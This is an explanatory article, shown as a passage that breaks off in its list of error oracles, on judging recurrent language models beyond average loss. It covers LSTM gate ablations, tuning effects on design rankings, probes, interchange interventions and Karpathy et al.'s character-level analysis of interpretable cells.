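# Evaluating what recurrent neural networks learn beyond aggregate loss: ablation and behavioural tests

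## Recurrent networks, average loss, and the tests that go beyond it

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. Like other neural networks, it consists of simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights, which training sets through many small corrections on examples. Engineers have used RNNs for speech recognition, handwriting, machine translation and language modelling, which means predicting the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is the unit in which the model reads, and can be a character, a word or a piece of a word.

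Researchers usually judge a language model by its aggregate loss, which is its prediction error averaged over all the tokens in text it did not see in training. This single number is easy to compute and useful for ranking models, and for a long time researchers who studied RNNs used little else. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, pointed out that even studies that removed gates and connections had looked only at the effect on the final test score. Whether that score can show how a network works depends on what the score includes, and a few equations answer most of that question.

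### The recurrent step

In the simplest RNN, which Elman described in 1990, the new state is a squashed mixture of the old state and the current input. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, write it as

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(V h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input vector at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $g$ is a function such as tanh that acts on each number separately. The softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The weight matrices $U$, $W$ and $V$ stay the same at every step, so when the network reaches the thousandth word, its only information about the previous 999 is in the hidden state.

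In principle, $h$ can hold information from the first word, but in plain RNNs it mostly reflects recent input. Jurafsky and Martin give two reasons. The same numbers must both support the current prediction and carry information forward for later ones. Training also sends an error signal backwards through the sequence by repeated multiplication, which tends to shrink the signal to zero (the vanishing gradient problem). Their example is the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full". Predicting "was" is easy because its singular subject, "airline", comes right before it. To predict "were", the network must retain the plural "flights" while reading past the singular "airline".

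The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector, the memory cells $c_t$, and three gates that control it:

$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$
$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$
$$g_t = \tanh(U_g h_{t-1} + W_g x_t) \quad \text{(proposed new content)}$$
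$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. At each step, the forget gate controls how much of each old cell value survives, the input gate how much new content is added, and the output gate how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. Small differences in the forget gate compound over time. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 keeps 37% of its original content after 100 steps, compared with less than 0.003% at 0.9. Because the cell is updated by addition, the error signal can also travel back through it without dying out, as long as the forget gate stays close to 1. Some trained cells can even be interpreted by eye.

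The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler than the LSTM and has no separate memory vector. One gate blends the old state with a newly computed candidate, and another controls how much of the old state enters that candidate.

Most large language models today are transformers and do not work this way. Their softmax attention stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, compares a query vector from the current token with all the keys, and returns an average of the values weighted by the match. The store grows with the text. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) showed that if a plain product of feature vectors replaces the softmax comparison, a running sum can stand in for the whole store. In the simplified form that Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, give,

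$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i$$

This is linear attention, a recurrent network whose state $S_t$ is a matrix of fixed size. Each step writes one key–value pair into the matrix. If the keys are orthogonal and have length one, a query equal to $k_i$ returns exactly $v_i$. Only $d$ such keys can exist in $d$ dimensions, so the pairs interfere once the text holds more than $d$ of them.

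Later designs let the network erase what it has stored. Some multiply the old matrix by a forget gate, $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$. Others use the delta rule, $S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$, which takes the difference between the new value and the one the matrix already returns for the current key, and writes a fraction $\beta_t$ of it to the matrix. State space models (SSMs) such as Mamba have similar updates, and *M$^2$RNN* (2026) writes many models from both families as $H_t = H_{t-1} A(x_t) + B(x_t)$. Unlike Elman's network and the LSTM, these models apply no squashing function between one state and the next, which allows fast parallel training but limits what the recurrence can compute.

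### Cross-entropy and perplexity

After reading the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}$, the model assigns a probability $q(w \mid w_{<t})$ to every possible next token $w$. Its loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.61. These figures are in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm; with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The aggregate loss over a test text of $N$ tokens is the average cross-entropy,

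$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log q(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

and perplexity is its exponential, $e^L$ (or $2^L$ if $L$ is in bits, which gives the same number). Perplexity is easier to picture. A cross-entropy of 6 bits, as Lascarides, in *FNLP lecture 6*, explains, means a perplexity of 64, the uncertainty of a choice among 64 equally likely options.

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives an example with a language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A second model gives red 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, and its perplexity on the test text "red red red red blue" is 1.89. The second model is clearly better on this text overall, but it gives the one blue token a probability of only 0.1, compared with 0.33 from the first model. Its higher probabilities for the four red tokens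 more than offset this when perplexity is calculated over the whole text.

The level of the loss means little by itself. Lascarides puts the case of a model with a cross-entropy of 5.2 on some corpus and asks whether that is good. There is no way to tell, because some text is simply more predictable than other text. To see where the text comes in, let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token in some context. The expected loss of the model is then

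$$H(p,q) = -\sum_w p(w) \log q(w)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$ splits it in two:

$$H(p,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The term $H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. For example, a text made of fair coin tosses has an entropy of 0.69 nats per toss, and no model can achieve a lower loss in the long run. A model that always gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.20 nats per toss, of which 0.51 is the divergence. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) states the same identity for whole sequences, per token.

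When two models with the same vocabulary run on the same text, the entropy is the same for both and cancels when their losses are compared, so a lower expected loss means a smaller divergence from the data. But nobody knows the entropy of English exactly, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) adds that the loss on a single word cannot alone show how much of it comes from the text and how much from the model. *N-gram Language Models* notes that lower perplexity usually goes along with better performance on practical tasks but does not guarantee it.

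### What the average leaves open

The formula for $L$ uses only the output probabilities $q$ from the network, not its weights or its states $h_t$, $c_t$ and $S_t$. Two networks that give the same probabilities in every context therefore have the same loss on every text, however they compute them.

Two networks can produce the same outputs from different hidden states. For example, we can shuffle the hidden units of a plain RNN with a permutation matrix $P$, replacing $U$ by $PUP^\top$, $W$ by $PW$ and $V$ by $VP^\top$, and shuffling the starting state to match. Every hidden state becomes $Ph_t$ and every output stays the same. This only relabels the units, and few people would call the result a different mechanism. But the differences can go beyond relabelling. In the two-layer linear networks of *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), the weights and hidden representations can change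 continuously while the output stays the same. The networks along such a path differ in how easily a linear readout can extract information from them and in how sensitive they are to noise.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proves that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a twin without recurrence that matches its input–output behaviour at that delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, however many trials are run. In the paper's worked example, recordings from a single internal unit favour the correct network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

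A model's outputs constrain its internal representations to some degree. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two models behave identically and meet certain technical conditions, the representations in their final layers differ only by an invertible affine map (a reversible linear transformation plus a shift). This result depends on the behaviour being identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose output distributions diverge very little but whose internal representations are highly dissimilar. Separately trained networks match each other only approximately, so the second result is probably more relevant in practice.

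A more ordinary weakness of average loss is that it combines losses on different kinds of token. The following example uses invented figures. Two models run on a test text of 10,000 tokens, of which 9,900 are common and 100 are rare. For simplicity, each model's loss is constant within each group.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of 9,900 common tokens (nats) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Loss on each of 100 rare tokens (nats) | 1.00 | 1.90 |
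| Average loss | 1.0000 | 0.9991 |
| Perplexity | 2.718 | 2.716 |
| Probability given to the right rare token | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Model B's total loss is 99 nats lower than Model A's on the common tokens, a hundredth of a nat per token, and 90 nats higher on the rare ones. B therefore has the better average, by a margin that most readers would call a tie, but it gives the correct rare token less than half the probability that A does. Its loss on the rare tokens could rise to 1.99 nats per token before the two averages were equal. If those 100 rare tokens are the places where a verb must agree with a distant noun, B handles agreement worse despite its better average.

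Ordinary text also contains few sentences like the one about the flights, and two models can agree closely on everything in a test set and still differ on inputs it lacks.

### The closer tests

For the problem in the table the remedy is simple. A sliced loss is the same average over a chosen set $S$ of token positions instead of all of them:

$$L_S = -\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} \log q(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

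In the invented example, the slice of rare tokens gives 1.00 for A and 1.90 for B, a clear difference. Slicing can show where in a text one model does better than another, but choosing the slice takes most of the work. Lindqvist and Orvieto want tokens that a model could copy from earlier in the same text. They take the second token of any two-token sequence that has already occurred there, but only if the sequence is rare in the corpus at large, with at most 1,250 occurrences per 10 billion tokens. This cap makes it less likely, though still possible, that a model learned the pair in training and doesn't need to look back.

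A behavioural test also looks only at outputs, but on inputs that the researcher builds to separate one hypothesis from another. For example, a researcher can give a model the words "The flights the airline was canceling" and compare the probabilities of "were" and "was" as the next word. A model that matches the verb to its subject will give "were" the higher probability, while one that matches it to the nearest noun will favour "was". The two completed sentences are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one feature and only one of them is grammatical. If the sentence had begun with "The flight", both rules would have predicted "was", and the test could not have distinguished them.

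This kind of test can show whether a model's outputs fit a given rule better than a named rival, but it can't rule out rivals that nobody thought of. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative. A list of keywords would produce the same labels. An input such as "Nobody could call this film great" would reveal that a classifier relied on keywords, but only a tester who already suspected this would write that sentence.

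A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations, the values its units take as it runs. To probe for grammatical number, a researcher could run the network on a thousand sentences, record the hidden state $h_t$ just before each main verb, and fit weights $a$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(a^\top h_t + b)$ predicts whether the subject is plural. If the prediction also works on sentences left out of the fitting, the state contains the subject's number in a form that a linear formula can extract. The course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) present probing as the way to find out what a model encodes, but the network may encode information without using it. A more powerful probe might also work out the property from the words itself, rather than find it already present in the activations.

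Researchers use ablation, which means removing something, to find out what a network needs or uses. The term covers three quite different operations, and results from one do not carry over to another.

Component ablation changes the architecture and retrains the network from scratch. For example, one could fix the forget gate of an LSTM at 1, so that $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, train this network on the same data and compare its loss with the original's. The comparison tests whether networks of this type need a forget gate to do well, but it doesn't show what the gate did in the original network, because the retrained network may have learned to compensate for its absence. If the loss is unchanged, the gate is dispensable, but the original network may still have used it.

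Unit ablation tests a trained network without changing its architecture. The researcher fixes one unit, such as a memory cell, at zero throughout each sentence and repeats the agreement test. If the model now assigns a higher probability to "was" after the flights sentence but performs as before on everything else, this particular network depends on that cell to track grammatical number. However, zeroing a cell can cause errors even if the cell carries no information. If its value normally stays near 0.8, the rest of the network has adjusted to that value. Ablating a cell that matters may also have no visible effect if another cell carries the same information.

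Data ablation removes one kind of example from the training text. One could delete every sentence in which a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb, retrain the model, and test it on the flights sentence. If the model still prefers "were", it must have learned to do so from simpler sentences. If it fails, it may have needed the deleted sentences, or it may only have had too little text, so a fair comparison also trains a model with an equal number of sentences deleted at random. The method can show which kinds of training examples a skill depends on, but not where in the network the skill is located.

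The interchange intervention, the most exact of these tools, replaces an internal activation with the one the same network computes on another input. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, argue for it on the grounds that behavioural measures reveal little about why an architecture succeeds or fails. They apply it to associative recall, in which a model must return the item paired with a cue earlier in the context. In their example, the model reads "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" and should answer 3.

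Changing the first C to an E leaves nothing in the string that connects C with 3, and the probability of 3 collapses. The next step is to run the changed string again, replacing the activation at one place, such as a certain layer when the network reads the 3, with the activation recorded from the intact string. The network computes everything downstream as usual. If the probability of 3 recovers, the network had by then stored the link between C and 3 at that place, and the answer depends on it. If it recovers only when the replacement happens at the final C, the network made the connection there.

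Unlike a probe, this procedure detects only information that the output depends on. In a recurrent network, later steps receive nothing from the past except the full state after a given step. Replacing that whole state, in every layer, just after the 3 will therefore always restore the answer, and it shows nothing about how the network stores the pair. An experiment is informative when it replaces one part of the network's activity and leaves the rest spoiled.

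## Removing parts of the LSTM and comparing final loss

An LSTM has three gates, two squashing functions and a memory cell, and it may not need all of them. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) tested this with a large-scale ablation study in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*. They changed one part of the design at a time and compared each retrained network with the standard LSTM.

Their standard LSTM follows the equations given earlier but adds peephole connections, which let the gates read the memory cell directly. Three of the eight variants fix one gate at 1, so that it stays open. Two others each remove a tanh, one on the new content $g_t$ (the input activation) and the other between the cell and the hidden state (the output activation). One has no peepholes, and one sets $f_t = 1 - i_t$, which couples the forget gate to the input gate. The last variant adds connections that feed the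 previous value of every gate into all the gates.

Greff and colleagues trained each design on three tasks: labelling each short frame of a speech recording with one of 61 speech sounds, turning pen movements into characters, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. They measured error rates on the first two tasks and a log loss like the one defined above on the third.

A changed network may need different training settings from the original, so they tuned every design separately on every task. They ran 27 searches (nine designs on three tasks), each with 200 runs that drew the layer size, learning rate, momentum and input noise at random. The 5,400 runs took almost 15 years of processor time. The table compares each variant's 20 best runs, chosen on validation data, with the standard LSTM's 20 best. "Worse" means a statistically significant drop in the average test score.

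| Change to the LSTM | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | worse | worse | worse |
| No output activation | worse | worse | worse |
| No input gate | worse | worse | no clear change |
| No output gate | worse | worse | no clear change |
| No input activation | worse | worse | no clear change |
| Coupled input and forget gates | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
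| No peepholes | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Extra connections between gates | no clear change | no clear change | worse |

No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Tuning each variant separately was worthwhile because the learning rate alone accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test scores. If all the variants had used the same learning rate, a badly tuned variant could easily have been mistaken for a bad design.

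Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, searched for a design better than the LSTM. Their program started from the LSTM and the GRU and repeatedly replaced, inserted or deleted operations at random. It discarded any design that could not learn to repeat five symbols, which left about 1,000 of 10,000 candidates, and evaluated 230,000 combinations of design and settings. The three best designs all resembled the GRU, and none beat the LSTM under every condition. The GRU itself did better than the LSTM on most tasks but worse on language modelling. Chung and colleagues had compared the two in 2014, with results that Greff and colleagues describe as mixed.

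Jozefowicz and colleagues also removed the LSTM's gates one at a time. One task was to add or subtract two numbers of up to eight digits with random letters scattered among them. The LSTM predicted 89% of the characters correctly, but only 29% without its forget gate, no better than a plain RNN. They tested language modelling on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of about a million words, and called the forget gate relatively unimportant there. This fits their accuracy figures, since the network predicted 8.9% of next words correctly with the gate and 8.8% without it. But in larger networks, removing the forget gate raised perplexity from 81.4 to 100.8, which is worse than the plain RNN's 97.7. Removing the input gate raised it to 85.1, and removing the output gate raised it to 82.3. Even within one paper, the apparent importance of a gate depends on the measure used and the size of the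 network.

### What a drop in the score supports

The forget gate result directly supports a claim about design, that an LSTM without a forget gate performs worse on Greff and colleagues' three tasks, at least with as much tuning as they did.

It is tempting to conclude further that the forget gate in a trained LSTM erases information the network no longer needs. This may be true, but the drop in the score has other possible explanations. With the forget gate fixed at 1, the memory cell becomes a running total:

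$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} i_j \odot g_j$$

Each term lies between −1 and 1, so the total can grow to almost 300 on a speech recording of 300 frames. The output activation is nearly flat at such values, since tanh(3) is already 0.995. The network could therefore fail either because it cannot discard old content or because its cells reach values where changes barely affect the hidden state. Coupling the gates fixes both problems, because it lets the cell forget and keeps its value between −1 and 1, so that variant's good scores don't show which problem causes the failure. We also can't tell from either explanation which cells in a working LSTM forget, or when.

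A score that barely changes is also easy to misread, because the remaining weights can learn to perform the removed part's function during retraining. Suppose a cell without a forget gate holds 0.6 and that value is no longer useful. The network could still learn to forget it by adding −0.6 to the cell, since the previous hidden state carries enough information about the cell to compute this correction.

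The output gate may be a real example of this. Without it, the hidden state is $\tanh(c_t)$, which Jozefowicz and colleagues note was enough to keep most of the LSTM's performance. The output gate is therefore nearly dispensable for language modelling, though it may still have a large effect in an LSTM that has one.

Switching off part of a trained network can seem to do far more damage than training a network without that part. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) switches off each type of attention in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that combines linear and ordinary attention. Perplexity rises from 7.6 to 268,337 with linear attention off, and to 625 with ordinary attention off. A model that predicted tokens only from their overall frequencies would have a perplexity much lower than 268,337. The remaining layers are therefore probably receiving inputs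 unlike any they met in training, and the result is weak evidence of how well a model designed without linear attention could perform.

### How tuning can change the ranking

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, showed how much a ranking of designs can depend on tuning. By then, two newer designs had better published perplexities on the Penn Treebank than the LSTM. The recurrent highway network, which passes its state through several processing steps for each word, had reached 65.4 with about 24 million parameters. NAS, a recurrent cell found by automated search, had reached 64.0 with about 25 million. The published figure for an LSTM with 28 million parameters was 69.0.

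Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same parameter budget and used an automatic tuner to set the learning rate, the regularisation and the division of parameters between the word embeddings and the recurrent layers. At 24 million parameters, the LSTM now came first with 58.3, followed by NAS with 59.7 and the highway network with 62.2. The LSTM also came first on a second corpus, Wikitext-2. All three designs had improved, but the highway network had improved less than the LSTM, probably because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly.

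They also retrained their best models with new random seeds and found that perplexity on the Penn Treebank varied by about 0.4. They concluded that a difference of 1.0 was reliable for models trained their way. If roughly the same margin applies when Jozefowicz and colleagues remove gates, the 19 points lost by removing the forget gate are well beyond chance, but the 0.9 points lost by removing the output gate could be noise.

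Their usual LSTM limits the input gate so that cell values stay between −1 and 1. In a side experiment, they removed this limit from a four-layer network, and perplexity rose from 58.3 to 61.3 even though the forget gate was still there. The same change slightly lowered perplexity in a smaller one-layer network. Keeping cell values bounded can evidently affect perplexity on its own, which makes it harder to attribute a forget gate's whole effect to forgetting.

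Most ablation studies cannot do this much tuning. They usually train the reduced model with settings that suit the full model, which puts the reduced model at a disadvantage.

### From removed parts to an account of the LSTM

In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) deliberately put their reduced networks at this disadvantage by training them with settings chosen for the full LSTM. They wanted to show that one part of the LSTM contributes little, and good results under these conditions would be stronger evidence for that.

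Their argument starts from the update of the memory cell. Substituting the equation for $c_{t-1}$ into the one for $c_t$, then the one for $c_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start gives

$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_j^t \odot g_j, \qquad w_j^t = i_j \odot f_{j+1} \odot f_{j+2} \odot \dots \odot f_t$$

The LSTM's cell state is a weighted sum of the candidate values computed so far. Each candidate's weight is the value of the input gate at the step that produced it, multiplied by every forget gate value since.

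In a standard LSTM the content $g_j$ comes from a small RNN of its own, since $g_j = \tanh(U_g h_{j-1} + W_g x_j)$ depends on the previous hidden state. Levy and colleagues suspected that this inner RNN was unnecessary and that the weighting did most of the work. They replaced it with a linear function of the current word, $g_j = W_g x_j$, then simplified the network in other ways, and retrained each version. Their perplexities on the Penn Treebank, for two sizes of network, were:

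| Network | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| No inner RNN | 80.5 | 76.0 |
| No inner RNN and no output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| No inner RNN, and gates that see only the current word | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| Inner RNN alone, without gates or memory cell | 140.9 | 126.1 |

Removing the inner RNN improved perplexity at both sizes and made little difference in question answering, parsing and translation. This is good evidence that these tasks do not require the inner RNN, especially as the settings favoured the full LSTM.

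The same settings make the last row less reliable. In the large configuration, the inner RNN alone is 47 points worse than the full LSTM, whereas Jozefowicz and colleagues, who tuned their plain RNN, found a gap of only 16 points. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the networks differ in size and other details, but poor tuning probably explains part of the 47-point gap.

The weighted-sum account of what an LSTM computes is partly algebra, since the formula holds for every LSTM, whatever it has learned. The account also claims that the items in the sum depend on single words and hardly at all on context. This is true of the simplified networks because they were built that way, but in a full LSTM each $g_j$ can depend on everything the network has read before step $j$. It remains open whether a trained LSTM uses that context in $g_j$ to any useful extent, since the simplified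 networks learned their weights without that option. Setting $U_g$ to zero in a trained LSTM, without retraining, would test this more directly, though it could disrupt the network because the other weights were learned with $U_g$ present.

### Why designers still work this way

Karpathy and colleagues' objection to relying on the final test score is fair if the aim is to understand a particular network. But a designer usually wants to know whether a part is worth the computation it uses, and the final score of a network retrained without that part is the right measure. It isn't a problem if the other weights compensate for a missing gate, because the designer can then leave the gate out. Greff and colleagues' results suggested that designers could save computation by dropping the peepholes and coupling two gates.

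The method also takes little of researchers' time, because it uses the real task and needs no specially built sentences or theory of what the part does. Jozefowicz and colleagues found their most practical improvement by comparing scores this way. With small random starting weights, a forget gate begins near 0.5, so an error signal sent back through a cell halves at every step. Adding 1 to the gate's input raises the starting value to about 0.73. This change brought the LSTM close to the GRU on tasks where it had lagged, and lowered its perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 81.4 to 79.8.

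Researchers still judge parts of recurrent language models by perplexity alone. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) reports the effect of removing Mamba-2's gating factor, which shrinks the old state at each step much as a forget gate does. On WikiText-103, perplexity rises from 27.55 to 32.16 in a model with 14.5 million parameters, but only from 21.38 to 21.71 in one with 110 million. Removing the short convolution also raises perplexity less in the larger model. Larger networks may have more ways to make up for a missing part. Whatever the reason, a ranking of parts in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

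*2Mamba2Furious* (Mongaras and Larson, 2026) added single parts of Mamba-2 to plain linear attention, rather than removing parts from a complete network, in models of about 300 million parameters. Mamba-2's decay, the same kind of forgetting, lowered the test loss from 3.13 to 2.98, and a modified version lowered it to 2.88. A gate on the output left it at 3.13. Adding parts can give different results from removing them, because when two parts do the same job, adding either one to a bare network can help, while removing either one from a complete network can do little harm.

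*CyFA* (2026), which introduces another linear recurrent model, reports scores for recalling information from the context alongside perplexity. Removing the forget gate raises perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 48.17 to 115.89 and lowers average recall by 5.2 points. Adding an activation function common in linear attention improves both perplexities in the comparison but lowers average recall from 33.25 to 32.26, and the final model leaves it out. The drop in recall is small enough that another training run might reverse it, but a comparison based only on perplexity would have favoured keeping the function.

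## Breaking the loss of a character-level LSTM into kinds of error

Studies that remove gates compare networks by a single score. Karpathy and colleagues left their networks intact and tried to break the score down into kinds of error. They chose models that predict text one character at a time because text has easily checked patterns at this level, such as a bracket that must eventually close.

They used two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. The novel has about 3.3 million characters, almost all of them plain English prose. They took 6.2 million characters from the kernel code, which is full of brackets, comments and indentation. On each text they trained plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs with one, two or three layers and about 50,000 to 1.3 million parameters (the plain RNNs had at most 400,000).

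For comparison, they built n-gram models, which don't use neural networks. An n-gram model predicts the next character from what followed the same last few characters in the training text, and uses a shorter string when it has rarely or never seen the longer one. Their 20-gram model uses only the last 20 characters. The table gives the test loss of the best network of each type, in nats per character.

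| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 1.239 | 1.116 |
| LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |
| 20-gram model | 1.195 | 0.889 |

On the novel, the best recurrent network has a perplexity of 2.94 per character, compared with 3.30 for the 20-gram model. The LSTM and the GRU perform almost equally well and tend to rank the same character as most likely, while the plain RNNs make different predictions from both.

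Karpathy and colleagues call the losses only weak evidence that the LSTM and the GRU beat the n-gram model by remembering things from more than 20 characters back. An n-gram model has to match exact strings, so a network could beat it by making better use of the same 20 characters. On the novel, the n-gram model did no better with 20 characters of context than with seven. Its smoothing method, which adjusts the counts for rare strings, was designed for words and may not suit characters.

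### Where the LSTM beats the 20-gram model

To find where the advantage came from, Karpathy and colleagues averaged the probability that each model gave each character in the places where that character was correct. On the kernel code, the LSTM had its largest advantages on characters that structure a program, including closing brackets, semicolons and tabs. On the novel, it did much better on the carriage return, which ends a line about every 70 characters. To predict a carriage return well, a model must keep some record of how long the current line is, and 20 characters of context are too few for that.

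The 20-gram model did better on some characters too, mostly capital letters and digits. Several of these are uncommon, so chance may explain part of the difference.

The closing brace, which ends a block of code in C, tests memory more directly because its opening brace can be tens or hundreds of characters back. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the test text by their distance from the opening brace. Up to 20 characters, where the opening brace is still within the 20-gram model's context, the LSTM was only slightly better. Beyond that, the 20-gram model's average probability for the closing brace stayed roughly flat, while the LSTM's lead grew until the distance reached about 60 characters. At longer distances, the lead slowly shrinks according to one version of the paper and stays about constant according to the workshop version.

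The test shows that the LSTM uses information from more than 20 characters back, but this need not be the opening brace. Kernel code indents each block by one more tab, and the closing brace usually stands on its own line, one tab further left than the line before. A network that remembered only the indentation of the previous line could often guess that a brace was coming. Running the same test on code without indentation would distinguish the two explanations.

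The test also covers only places where a closing brace is correct, so a model could score well by predicting closing braces too often. This is unlikely to explain much of the LSTM's lead, because its overall loss is also lower, but the average probability on other characters at similar positions would have shown whether it does.

### Cells that a person can read

Karpathy and colleagues also examined individual memory cells in the LSTMs by colouring each character in passages of text according to the cell's value of $\tanh(c_t)$. Some cells followed easily recognisable patterns. One starts high on each line of the novel and declines with every character until the line ends. It therefore tracks the position in the line, which the model needs to predict the carriage return. Another switches on inside quotation marks. In the kernel models, some cells switch on inside comments, strings or the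 condition of an "if" statement, and one grows stronger as the indentation deepens.

The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. This is surprising because training used truncated backpropagation, which sent the error signal back through only 100 characters at a time. No single weight update could directly connect opening and closing quotation marks that far apart. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first learned to follow shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

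The LSTM equations make this plausible. The network applies the same weights at every step, so a rule that keeps a cell on from the 50th character to the 51st can also keep it on from the 200th to the 201st. Unless the network refreshes the cell as it reads, the forget gate must stay very close to 1. At 0.99, only 10% of the cell's original value would remain after 230 characters.

Their results from early training also fit this suggestion. During the first three passes through the training text, they compared the LSTM's predictions with those of simple neural networks that see only the last one, two, three or four characters. The LSTM at first behaved most like the one-character network, then most like the two-, three- and four-character networks in turn. It apparently learned shorter dependencies before longer ones, although this comparison covers only dependencies of up to four characters.

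Karpathy and colleagues then measured and plotted how often each gate was nearly open (above 0.9) or nearly shut (below 0.1) on the test text. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. The researchers call the cells with these gates nearly perfect integrators, meaning that the cells keep adding new content without losing the old. No forget gate was nearly shut all the time, so every cell carried something forward at least some of the time. In the first layer, most gates stayed between the two thresholds, and the researchers could not explain why.

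A threshold of 0.9 is too low to show that a cell has long memory. A forget gate that stays at 0.91 would count as nearly open at every step, yet its cell would lose half its content within eight characters. The coloured passages are better evidence because they show a cell holding a value over a long stretch of text.

The researchers picked the cells shown in those passages by eye from networks with hundreds of cells, and they don't report how often the quotation cell is right over the whole test text. With so many cells and so many patterns to look for, a few cells will probably seem meaningful in a short passage by chance. A cell that holds steady for 230 characters and changes at the closing quotation mark is harder to dismiss as chance, but an accuracy score would have been more convincing.

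The chosen cells may also be unusual. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that each word a network reads generally changes almost every hidden unit, and that one unit can respond strongly to many different words. They criticise earlier visualisations for selecting a few units that are easy to interpret. Most of what an LSTM stores may be spread over many cells, and colouring one cell at a time would not reveal it.

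Bracket cells, at least, also turn up in searches that don't target them. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) automatically ranked the units of translation networks by how closely they correlate with units in other networks. Units that detect parentheses ranked highly in most of the models. Often one unit predicted parentheses well and the next best did much worse, so this property seems to be concentrated in a single unit.

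Researchers have used probes to study properties that are less concentrated in single cells. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained GRUs with 15 hidden units to solve sums such as (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)). They could not tell from visualisation alone how the networks did this, so they proposed two possible strategies, one that stores the result of each bracket and one that keeps a running total. They worked out what the hidden state would have to contain at each step under each strategy, then trained probes to predict these quantities. The results favoured the running total. Unlike the search for readable cells, this approach tests a hypothesis stated in advance.

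Karpathy and colleagues never switched off any of their interpretable cells, so the LSTM might predict closing quotation marks just as well without the quotation cell. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues later removed the units they had identified in translation and language models and measured performance again, in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018).

### Sorting the errors with oracles

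For the largest part of their analysis, Karpathy and colleagues returned to the outputs. They counted an error wherever a model gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. By this definition, their best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on the 330,000 test characters of *War and Peace*, or 42%. They then removed the errors in stages. Each stage used what they call an oracle, a rule that forgives every error of a certain kind as if someone had supplied the answer. They applied the oracles in this order:

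1. The n-gram oracle forgives an error if any of nine n-gram models, which see between one and nine characters, gave the correct character a probability above 0.5. These are errors that the LSTM might have avoided by making better use of the last few characters.
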